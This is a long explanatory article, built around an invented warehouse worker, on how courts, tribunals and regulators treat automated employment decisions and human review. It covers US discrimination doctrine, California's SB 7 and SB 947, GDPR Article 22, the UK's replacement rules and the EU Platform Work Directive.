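# Automated Employment Decisions in Court and Arbitration: Human Review and the Defence That the Machine Decided

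## What an automated employment decision is and how it is challenged

An automated decision system is software that produces a score, ranking, flag or decision about a worker or job applicant, whether or not it uses machine learning. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, employers increasingly use these systems to hire, set schedules, assign tasks and track performance. They also use them to discipline people, for example by tracking workplace violations automatically. When a worker contests the result, the employer has to justify it to a judge, tribunal, regulator or arbitrator, and part of the dispute is about who or what made the decision.

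An invented example helps distinguish the possibilities. Ruth packs orders in a warehouse. Over six months she misses nine shifts, four of them for treatment of a chronic illness. The company's attendance software reads the time clock, adds up missed shifts and flags anyone with more than eight. It flags Ruth, and a week later the company dismisses her. The time clock doesn't record reasons for absence, so the software counts the shifts she missed for treatment the same as any others.

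### Four arrangements

Those facts don't show how much the software had to do with the dismissal. It may have decided alone, so that the ninth absence triggered a termination letter and shut off Ruth's badge, and nobody at the company looked at her case until she complained. European data protection law restricts such decisions, which lawyers call solely automated because no human takes a real part in them.

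Alternatively, the software may make the decision and a manager approve it, for example by clicking a button beside each flagged name on a weekly list. If the manager checks nothing before clicking, the approval is a rubber stamp, and Ruth would have a good argument that her dismissal was still solely automated.

In another version, the software advised a supervisor by flagging Ruth. He also opened her file, asked her about the absences and knew he was free to keep her on. In the last version, the time clock only stored the missed shifts, and a supervisor read through the entries, counted nine and made the decision. Software that only records is not an automated decision system, because it produces no score or flag.

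A manager can sign off on a system's decision or use its output as advice, and both can leave the same record of a flag, a name and a signature. The difference is whether she had the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result. The best evidence of that would be how long she spent on each case and how many flags she overruled, and the employer holds it.

California has tried to write some of these distinctions into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its definition, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), is narrower than the one above. It covers processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence that issue a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human discretion, and that materially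 affect people. It excludes calculators and databases, and presumably a time clock that only records. An employer may not rely "solely" on such a system for discipline or termination. If it relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as the personnel file.

Ruth's case is hard to classify because a program that adds up missed shifts and compares the total with eight might be data analytics or just a calculator that applies a rule. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, a legal commentary, treats attendance analytics as potentially covered and notes that the legislature left "primarily relies" undefined. If the law applies, the outcome for someone like her could be simple. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software reads timecards and flags chronic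 absence, a reviewer opens the file and finds protected leave, and the employer is then barred from using the flag to dismiss the worker.

### Routes of challenge

The claims Ruth can bring depend mostly on where she works and for whom. In Britain, Australia and some other countries, she could claim unfair dismissal. A British employer has to show that it dismissed her for a reason the law accepts, such as conduct or capability, and the tribunal then judges whether it acted reasonably in treating that reason as enough to dismiss her. She usually needs a minimum period of service, but she does not have to show discrimination. An employer that never asked why she was absent is vulnerable to this claim even if it counted her absences correctly.

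The United States has no general equivalent. In nearly every state, a private employer may dismiss a worker for any lawful reason unless a contract provides otherwise. Most union contracts require just cause, which the arbitrators Mittenthal and Vaughn, in *Working at the Margins of Just Cause*, describe as a duty on management to show a valid reason for discipline and a penalty that fits the offence and the employee's history. The 2006 paper does not deal with automated decision systems, but it discusses "no-fault" attendance plans, which are close to Ruth's case. Under these plans, each absence counts as an occurrence and a set number of occurrences brings dismissal. Mittenthal and Vaughn think most such plans conflict with just cause, because the arbitrator can ask only whether the employee was absent and whether an exclusion applied, not whether the absence was misconduct. The same difficulty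 arises when software counts the absences, and arguably when a clerk does.

If Ruth worked for a city or a state school, she might have a constitutional claim. US public employees who can be dismissed only for cause have a due process right to notice of the charges, an explanation of the employer's evidence and a chance to respond before they are dismissed. An employer should be able to explain a simple absence count easily, but would find it harder to explain a score that nobody on its side can break down.

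Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom gives workers rights over how their data is processed. Ruth could ask for the data the company holds about her. If the decision was solely automated and had serious effects on her, she could also invoke the restrictions on such decisions, usually by demanding that a person review it. She could complain to a regulator as well as sue. These rights do not directly address whether nine absences justify dismissal.

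SB 947, a related law, regulates the use of the system but gives Ruth no direct right to sue. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. According to the commentary on the "No Robo Bosses Act", workers will probably try to bring claims through a separate California law that lets employees enforce the labour code. A union can waive the statute if the waiver is explicit and the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management.

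### Discrimination law

For an American worker without a union, discrimination law is often the only route. It has two main theories, and software affects them differently.

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination against a person because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. Employers rarely put such a motive in writing, so US courts usually assess these claims with the three-step test from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), which the Supreme Court restated in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025).

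Ruth must first produce enough evidence to support an inference of discriminatory motive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026), this usually means showing that the worker has a protected trait, was otherwise qualified for the job, suffered an adverse action, and was treated worse than someone without the trait. Ruth might point to a healthy colleague who also missed nine shifts and kept his job. The Court calls this burden "not onerous".

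The company must then state a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason, such as "She went over the absence limit." At this step it must produce some evidence for the reason but does not have to persuade the court that the reason is true.

Ruth can then try to show that the reason was a pretext, meaning that it was not the real one. She could show that managers waived the flag for other people, or that someone lowered the limit from ten to eight after hearing about her illness. Proof that the software miscounted is weaker evidence of pretext, because the employer may have sincerely relied on the wrong count. The Supreme Court held in 1993 that a worker does not automatically win when the court rejects the employer's stated reason, and that the burden of persuasion stays with the worker throughout.

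British tribunals place more of the burden of proof on the employer. Once the worker has proved facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled against a Royal Mail postman who had not proved such facts about some thirty unsuccessful applications for technical jobs.

The American test may not last in its present form. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote in *Ames* that it "lacks any basis in the text of Title VII", the main federal statute on employment discrimination, and that lower courts are free to do without it. The Court declined in late 2025 to hear a direct challenge, so for now the test remains the usual method, including for age and disability claims and claims of retaliation for taking family or medical leave.

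Disparate treatment depends on human motive, with or without the three steps. If the software dismissed Ruth on its own, the only motives to examine are those of the people who chose the rule, set the limit or kept the system running after learning what it did.

Disparate impact is discrimination, regardless of motive, through a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group without sufficient job-related justification. The idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held, in FindLaw's summary, that seemingly neutral policies can be discriminatory even without proof of intent. Congress later wrote the test into Title VII. Once the worker has shown the disparity, the statute, as quoted in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, requires the employer to demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the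 position in question and consistent with business necessity". An employer that does so can still lose if it refuses a less harmful alternative practice, which *The Extension of Disparate Impact Theory to White Men* (Didech, 2022) gives as a separate way to establish a violation.

Suppose that women at the warehouse miss more shifts than men because more of them look after sick children, and that the limit of eight removes women at twice the rate of men. Under disparate impact the company has to defend the limit even though nobody intended this result, and a worker could propose a limit that doesn't count shifts missed for documented care.

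A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, to drop this theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). On 9 June 2026 the department published an opinion that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, employers need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose, and claimants must identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. Didech describes identifying such an alternative as one of two ways for claimants to win, but the opinion would make it a requirement. The EEOC rescinded two nearly forty-year-old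 guidance documents on 30 June, Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports.

Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, notes that the opinion neither changes Title VII nor removes the right of private plaintiffs to sue. The women at the warehouse could still bring their claim, though probably without the government's help.

### Who hears the case

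The same dismissal can come before different kinds of decision-maker. Labour arbitration is the final stage of a union grievance, in which a neutral person decides under the collective agreement. In individual employment arbitration, which is very different, an arbitrator privately decides one worker's claim because a clause in that worker's own contract provides for arbitration.

| Forum | Who brings the claim | Who must prove what | Is the result published? |
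|---|---|---|---|
| Court | The worker, a group of workers or sometimes a public agency | In a US disparate treatment case, the worker proves intent. In a disparate impact case, the worker proves the disparity and the employer justifies the practice | Judgments are generally public; settlements usually stay private |
| Employment tribunal | The worker | In a British unfair dismissal case, the employer proves its reason and the tribunal judges reasonableness | Generally yes |
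| Labour arbitration | The union | The employer proves just cause | Sometimes; publishers print a selection of awards |
| Individual employment arbitration | The worker, often under a clause that bars group claims | Normally the same as in court, since the arbitrator applies the same law | Rarely |

The differences in the last column limit what anyone can find out about automated decisions. Court and tribunal rulings are easy to find, labour awards are only partly available, and individual arbitration leaves little public record. If Ruth signed an arbitration clause on her first day, her case may never appear in any collection of decisions, whatever the outcome. A lack of reported American cases about a type of software is therefore weak evidence that workers accept it.

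The bar on group claims makes disparate impact hard to prove, because proof requires figures on many workers and a person arbitrating alone over one dismissal has little means of getting them.

### Three forms of the "machine decided" defence

Ruth's employer will probably rely on the software in its answer. The "machine decided" defence is any argument that uses the software to justify a decision or disclaim responsibility for it, and it takes three forms.

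In one, the company argues that the system applied a neutral rule. It flagged everyone with more than eight absences, and Ruth had nine. This is a serious answer to a claim of disparate treatment, because uniform application is evidence against a hidden motive. It is much weaker against a claim of disparate impact, which challenges the effects of a neutral rule. It is only part of an answer for an arbitrator applying just cause, because the penalty still has to fit the person.

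A company may argue that the software or its vendor made the decision. Vendors argue that they only supply a tool and their customers decide. *Mobley v. Workday*, a US case in which job applicants allege that Workday's screening software disqualified people aged 40 and over, shows how this division between vendor and customer can affect access to evidence. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), written for employers, describes a ruling of 29 May 2026 in which a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the customers own it under Workday's contract. The firm tells employers to expect subpoenas and not to assume that outsourcing a hiring function also outsources the legal risk.

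The remaining form of the defence is that a person decided, so the rules on automation do not apply. In Ruth's case, the employer would argue that her manager saw the flag, considered it and signed the letter, so the decision was not solely automated.

It is hard for the company to hold the last two positions together, because it has to say that its own people had no real part in the decision to disclaim it, but that they did to escape the rules on automation. The company would like to answer a disability claim by saying that the manager knew nothing of Ruth's illness and simply went by the flag, but answer a data protection complaint by saying that the manager reviewed Ruth's file. If the illness was in the file, the two accounts cannot both be true.

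An employer can sometimes say in one forum that software made a decision and in another that a person did. Both accounts may be true if software handled one stage and a person another, as when a program screens out most applicants and a manager chooses among the rest. Lawyers may also argue in the alternative, and accounts given in two different countries may never be compared. But an American plaintiff who obtains both accounts can use the inconsistency as evidence of pretext.

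California's new law brings the choice into a single proceeding. Once an enforcer has shown that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it met the corroboration and notice duties. The clause refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", where deactivation means a platform's removal of a worker from its app. "Deactivation" looks like a leftover from drafts summarised in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), and it is unclear how the clause applies to a dismissal that is not disciplinary. A dismissal for absence would normally count as disciplinary, so Ruth's employer would have to show that the manager had reasons of her own or produce whatever she used to corroborate the flag.

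## The case for treating a system's output as an ordinary business reason

Ruth's supervisor could have counted nine absences by hand and dismissed her, and in most of the United States that would have been lawful unless the absences were legally protected. Employers' groups see no reason to hold the company to a stricter legal standard because a program counted them.

The argument starts from a private employer's freedom to decide what it values. A warehouse operator may value attendance over skill, or speed over accuracy, even if every competitor thinks this foolish. American law generally allows an employer to act on a bad reason, as long as it is not a forbidden one such as race, age or the use of protected leave.

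Software also applies the same rule to everyone. A supervisor who decides case by case can excuse absences for a worker he likes, and discrimination plaintiffs often build their cases from such exceptions. Employers therefore have a serious objection to compulsory human review, because each time a reviewer overrules the system for one worker and not for another, he creates a comparison that the next plaintiff can use. Some research also finds that managers who overrule hiring tests choose worse workers.

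A system can also store the date, inputs and threshold for a decision, while a manager's impression may leave only a note. SHRM (2025), a professional body for human resources managers, credits these tools with "smarter, more objective workforce decisions", but the figures it cites measure how quickly HR departments are adopting analytics. They don't measure whether decisions improved. The argument about records is stronger, though it also helps workers, because Ruth's lawyer could use the log to check whether the company applied its limit to everyone.

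Finally, employers say that existing law already punishes the outcomes people fear. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Workday, points to California civil rights regulations in force since October 2025. They prohibit employers from using automated systems that discriminate, even where the system only assists a human, and require employers to keep the system's data for four years. But these rules deal with discrimination, so if the software miscounts the shifts of a healthy packer with no union and no protected leave, she probably has no claim. Employers would reply, correctly, that she would have no claim if a clerk had miscounted them either, and much of the disagreement is about whether that is acceptable.

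### Business judgment

US courts hearing discrimination claims do not judge whether an employer's decision was wise. A leading statement of this rule, known as the business judgment principle, is *Chapman v. AI Transport* (2000), decided by the full bench of the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The company had turned down an older applicant, citing his frequent job changes and a poor interview, and he sued for age discrimination. The court ruled for the company, saying that courts are not a "super-personnel department". It held that if a reason might motivate a reasonable employer, the plaintiff must show that it was not the real reason, and cannot win by arguing that it was unwise.

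Suppose Ruth's warehouse replaces its absence limit with a monthly score out of 100, based on packing speed, errors and idle time, and dismisses anyone below 60. Ruth scores 57. Her expert might persuade the court that the score gives too much weight to speed and that Ruth is one of the better packers. Under *Chapman* this would not normally help her, since the company is free to prefer fast packers to careful ones. Evidence of pretext, such as a younger colleague who scored 55 and kept her job, would help her more.

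Under *Chapman*, an employer may also rely on something as subjective as a bad interview, provided it gives a clear and reasonably specific factual basis for its opinion. Employers can fairly argue that a score is easier to defend than an impression. This seems right for Ruth's score, because the company can show her speed, errors and idle minutes. It is less clear for an "engagement" score of 57 that nobody at the company can break down, because the employer may have no specific facts to support it.

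### Honest belief

A related rule protects employers that get the facts wrong. In *Kariotis v. Navistar* (1997), the company dismissed an employee on medical leave after knee surgery because surveillance footage had convinced managers that she was exaggerating her disability. The federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin accepted that the investigation could have been better. It still ruled for Navistar on her discrimination claims, because an employer that acts on a sincere but mistaken belief has not discriminated.

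The appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee requires more than a sincere belief. In *Smith v. Chrysler* (1998), Chrysler had dismissed a worker it believed had given false answers about a sleep disorder on medical forms. The court ruled for Chrysler, but said an employer must show that it reasonably relied on particular facts before it at the time. The process need not be perfect, but the decision has to be reasonably informed and considered.

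The two versions can lead to different results when software makes an error. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a company whose AI cameras in delivery vans penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and the drivers lost bonuses. A similar fault could occur at the warehouse if a scanner credited some of Ruth's parcels to the packer beside her, giving her a score of 57 when her true score was 74. Under *Kariotis*, a manager who sincerely trusted the 57 has probably done enough. Under *Smith*, it matters what information the manager looked at. If she opened the parcel log and saw nothing odd, she relied on particular facts. If she saw only the score, the company has to persuade the court that a score counts as a particular fact, and Ruth would argue that it is a conclusion drawn from facts nobody looked at. An employer that had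 ignored repeated complaints about the scanner would struggle under either version.

So even the employers' own doctrine gives them some reason to have a person check the output. Business groups mostly accept that people should be involved, and SHRM describes these tools as a way to "augment rather than replace human judgment". But business groups object to the state making review compulsory and defining what counts as review.

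### California's SB 7

That objection was raised most publicly in California in 2025, over a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) covered any decision that materially affected a worker's pay, hours, schedule, evaluation, hiring, promotion, tasks, discipline or dismissal, among other things. "Worker" included independent contractors, so the bill covered drivers and couriers who work through platforms.

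Most of the bill concerned notice. Employers would have had to tell workers in writing at least 30 days before first using an automated decision system, and tell new workers within 30 days of hiring them. The notice would have had to state the kinds of decision affected, the categories of data, who built the system and any quota it measured. Job applicants would have learned of the system when they applied. Employers would also have had to keep a list of every system in use, and could not have used customer ratings as the main input for any employment decision.

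The duty of human review was much narrower, applying only to discipline, termination and deactivation, and only where the employer relied primarily on the system's output. A reviewer then had to look at the output and any other relevant information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, noted that the reviewer did not have to overturn anything and that the bill drew no clear line between relying "solely" and relying "primarily" on a system. After reading the file, a reviewer could have confirmed Ruth's dismissal based on her score.

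Business groups objected mainly to the bill's breadth. In a letter asking Governor Newsom for a veto, Wunderman (2025), president of the Bay Area Council, a business association, argued that the bill would regulate spreadsheet models and HR software that companies had used for decades, even where "a human, not a computer, is already in control". This criticism was fair for the notice rules, which applied to tools that merely assisted a manager, but weaker for the review duty, which a manager could avoid by not relying mainly on the output. SHRM proposed narrowing the definition to tools that "substantially" or "materially" assist a decision, and asked whether "discipline" included a verbal warning or a smaller bonus.

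A coalition of retailers, grocers and local chambers, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, also objected to treating contractors as employees, telling legislators that this contradicted existing law and set "a troubling precedent" (Law360, *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*). SHRM gave the example of a small business that uses software to detect misconduct by an outside IT contractor and must then investigate and disclose data before it can end the contract. State senator Choi (2025) objected that unions could waive the rules in their agreements while other employers had to follow them. But the waiver was available only if the agreement itself protected workers from algorithmic management.

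The best-known figure in the debate came from the state chamber, CalChamber (2025), which estimated in June that the bill would cost employers at least $524 million a year, and possibly more than $1 billion, because HR departments would need more staff. It assumed that only 2% of workers would use their right to a review of their data, an assumption it called conservative. But the estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, which let workers appeal decisions, including some about promotions and bonuses. The legislature removed that right, so the estimate is of little use for judging the cost of the bill that reached the governor.

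The Assembly passed SB 7 by 45 votes to 17 and the Senate by 28 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. In his message, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also said it restricted useful practices too broadly, such as the use of customer ratings, which can help an employer reward good workers. Finally, he said that forthcoming rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's data protection regulator, would partly cover automated discipline and dismissal, and that the state should see how well they worked first.

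Newsom's veto is good evidence that he found SB 7 too broad, but it does little to show that he thought a system's output should count as an ordinary business reason. He wrote that he shared McNerney's concern about automated discipline and dismissal, and he did not mention the cost to employers or say that requiring a human reviewer was wrong in principle.

Both sides then talked of compromise. CalChamber (2025) welcomed the veto and said business leaders were ready to work on "a thoughtful, targeted approach". According to Elletson's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025), McNerney promised a 2026 proposal "without undue burdens on businesses". The result was SB 947, which Newsom signed in September 2026. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* reports that, unlike SB 7, the law does not cover hiring,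 promotion, evaluation or independent contractors, and that it drops most of the requirements for notice before use.

CalChamber opposed SB 947 anyway, citing compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). This suggests that the review duty itself was a large part of what employers disliked in SB 7, along with the notices and the loose definitions. The review duty was also stricter in SB 947, which bars the employer from using an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate, while SB 7 only required the reviewer to look at other information.

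The Business Software Alliance made the most careful case against the 2026 bill, SB 947. The privacy agency had considered regulating tools that were a "key factor" in a human decision. It chose to regulate only decisions made without human involvement, though it knew critics feared that employers would keep a nominal reviewer. It defined human involvement as review by someone who understands the output, analyses other relevant information and has authority to change the result. The Alliance argued that SB 947 would reopen the question with a vaguer test, "primarily relies upon", before anyone had seen how the agency's rules worked in practice.

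The Alliance was right about timing. Businesses need not comply with the agency's rules until January 2027, so Newsom signed SB 947 before the start of the trial period he had asked for in his veto. Its argument about overlap is weaker. One dismissal could fall under both sets of rules, but SB 947 also covers decisions that the agency chose to leave out. A company whose qualified reviewer considers the file but gives most weight to the score would fall outside the agency's rules on automated decisions, but SB 947 would still require corroboration.

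### Where the argument holds

The employers' view describes American law fairly well in one setting, where a private employer dismisses an at-will worker and she claims intentional discrimination. Business judgment and honest belief are relevant there because the claim depends on the employer's motive. They do not defeat a disparate impact claim, because a sincere belief that a score is useful does not show that it is job-related. Under a union contract, an arbitrator can decide that the employer's decision was too harsh even if it was sincere.

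British law has its own honest belief test, but unfair dismissal law also demands fairness. Under *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), an employer that dismisses someone for suspected misconduct must genuinely believe in the misconduct, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. The employer keeps some latitude, because the tribunal does not ask whether it would have dismissed the worker itself. But if the warehouse treated Ruth's idle minutes as slacking and dismissed her without asking about them, its honest belief would not be a sufficient defence.

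The view also assumes that the employer knows its own reason. In *Chapman* and *Kariotis*, people could testify about what they had thought of the applicant or the employee. If the warehouse's software sends the dismissal letter itself, nobody has formed a belief about Ruth that a court could find honest. The company can still say it honestly trusted the system, but then it needs evidence for that trust, such as tests of the scanner or a record of how it dealt with complaints. And if a vendor built the score and keeps the weights secret, a manager could testify truthfully that Ruth scored 57 without being able to say what she did wrong.

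## The case for meaningful human review and what the laws require

A manager who knows only that Ruth scored 57 can't explain the dismissal to her, and Ruth can't persuade the manager to reverse it, because neither has any facts to argue about. Unions, data protection authorities and the legislators behind the newer statutes see this as the main objection to treating a score as an ordinary business reason. In their view, a dismissal requires judgment about circumstances the system did not record, made by someone the worker can persuade.

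### The argument for a reviewer

The case for human review is easier to make when an automated system lacks relevant facts. Ruth's time clock recorded nine absences but not the reasons for them, and a supervisor could have learned about the treatment by asking her. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, refers to people "mistakenly fired" by such systems and to more than 550 "bossware" products on the market.

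The evidence on how often software dismisses people unaided is thin. A coalition of unions and privacy groups, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cited a 2025 survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers and a fifth of those let it decide without human input. But the survey came from ResumeBuilder, which sells CV-writing tools. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) describes an OECD survey which found that 90% of American managers had at least one algorithmic management tool, against 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. Those figures show how common the tools are but give little indication of who makes the final decision.

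Employers can reasonably answer the point about missing facts by recording more of them. If the warehouse connected its attendance software to its leave records, the software would exclude Ruth's four treatment shifts. But suppose she missed two of the other five because a bus route closed, and has since arranged a lift with a neighbour. The database has no field for that. A supervisor can decide whether to believe her, and what she says can change his mind. More accurate software doesn't answer this part of the argument, which doesn't assume that the software is inaccurate. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, made a similar appeal to "the dignity of work" when she urged the governor to sign SB 947.

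European lawmakers were worried about automated decisions long before the current software existed. In 1978 France barred courts from basing judgments about a person's behaviour on an automated profile, and barred other decision-makers from relying on one alone. When the European Commission proposed a similar rule for the whole bloc in 1992, it warned that a computer's result looks objective and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and so abandon their own responsibility. The drafters knew that a person could take part in a decision without really making it, and most of the later law is an attempt to define what that person has to do.

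### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as losing a job does.

The article allows a company to automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Other articles require it to tell her that it makes automated decisions and to give her meaningful information about the logic involved.

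Contract and consent are both weak grounds for an automated dismissal. Regulators doubt that an employee can freely refuse her employer, so Ruth's consent would count for little. It is also hard to show that the contract made automation necessary when a manager could read her file in twenty minutes. The employer's better argument is usually that the decision was not solely automated, and the dispute is then about what the manager actually did.

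In guidelines revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities, then acting as the Article 29 Working Party, wrote that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles and has no real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, also says that reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation and consider factors beyond its inputs.

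Under these guidelines, a manager who clicks a button beside each name on a weekly list does not take Ruth's case out of Article 22. A manager who opens her file and is free to keep her on probably does take it out, even if he agrees with the flag. The guidelines do not bind courts, though, and many real reviewers fall between these two examples, as Dutch judges found in litigation against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

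Regulators have also enforced the right to human intervention where nobody disputed that the decisions were automated. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, which runs the delivery app Glovo in Italy, €2.6 million. Among other breaches, the company had no procedure for riders to obtain human intervention or contest the algorithm's decisions, some of which excluded them from work.

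### SCHUFA and scores that others rely on

Article 22 has a gap if one company calculates a score and another acts on it, because the first can say it decided nothing and the second can say a person decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency how it had scored her, it gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act, so she sued, and an administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the EU Court whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

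The EU Court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR where a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The EU Court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have no effective protection, because the lender did not know how the score worked and the agency, which did, would owe her nothing under Article 22. The Court also confirmed that the article is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person has not objected.

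The ruling is about credit, but its reasoning fits a vendor that scores job applicants for employers that nearly always reject low scorers. It may also matter to an employer that builds its own score. The warehouse in Ruth's case could not rely on the separation between two companies, but the Court's argument about a gap in protection would be weaker there because one company would hold both the score and the file. Even so, it would be odd if a manager's approval counted for less when the score came from outside. The Court did not say how strongly a person must draw on a score before the rule applies, so a manager who overrules one flag in ten would be a hard case.

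### The proposal to amend Article 22

As of the start of December 2026, the EU has not amended Article 22. The Commission proposed a rewrite on 19 November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. It would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. That would remove the best argument against the exception in Ruth's case, that a manager was available. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could then become lawful simply because a company had designed its business around it.

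National governments seem to have resisted the proposed changes to Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed their apparent removal from a compromise text from early 2026. Governments agreed their common position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* covers pseudonymised data, research, breach notices and AI training, and mentions no change to automated decisions. Negotiations must wait until the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The proposal is therefore still pending, but it looks unlikely to pass in its original form.

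### Britain's replacement

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and later replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The new Articles 22A to 22D reverse the old rule by letting a company make significant decisions without human involvement, on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using data, including its own legitimate interests, as long as it provides safeguards. It must give the worker information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

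The Act adopts the regulators' idea by defining a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". It doesn't define "meaningful". It requires only that anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, and it lets ministers add detail by regulation.

The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data such as health records, which a company may use in a solely automated decision only under narrow conditions. This is awkward for Ruth, because software that counts her absences without any data on her illness falls under the looser rule. If the company gave the software her medical leave records to treat her more fairly, the stricter rule would apply.

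This change may matter less for British employees, because unfair dismissal law already requires employers to act reasonably. It is more serious for job applicants and self-employed couriers, who cannot claim unfair dismissal. They now get human review after the decision, if they ask for it.

### Platform workers in the EU

The EU has taken the opposite approach for people who work through apps. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. This applies even if the contract made automation necessary or the worker agreed to it. The rule protects self-employed couriers as well as employees. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) describes it as a ban on "firing by algorithm".

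The directive is also unusually specific about reviewers. Platforms must employ enough of them, give them the training and authority to override the system, and ensure they are competent to do so. Reviewers must also be protected from dismissal or discipline for using that authority. None of the other laws covered here protects reviewers in this way. The protection matters because a manager who expects trouble for overruling the software will not overrule it often.

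The platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and a contact person to discuss them with. If she asks for a review, it must give her a precise written answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate her. A courier who has lost her account therefore gets the two things supporters of human review ask for, a reason for the decision and a person with whom to dispute it. Australia deals with the same step through its Deactivation Code.

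Most EU member states had not written the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026. In late November Human Rights Watch counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. Eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft. A count by the news site EUobserver at the deadline added Lithuania, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive.

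Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute was not especially alarmed by the delay in implementing the directive where elections were due or had just taken place. She was more worried that the Czech government might use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to weaken protections elsewhere in labour law. The Commission can take late governments to court, and in 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers.

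The delay matters to individual workers because a directive is addressed to governments, and a worker generally can't rely on it directly against a private company. A courier in Berlin who loses her account in December 2026 still depends on Article 22 and German law, while one in Milan can use the new rules. The directive doesn't help Ruth, because she packs orders in a warehouse and doesn't work through a platform. A freelance rider in Milan now has a clearer right to a human decision than a warehouse employee there has under EU law.

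### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act classes AI used to recruit, evaluate, promote or dismiss workers as high-risk. The company that builds such a system must design it so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse the result. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

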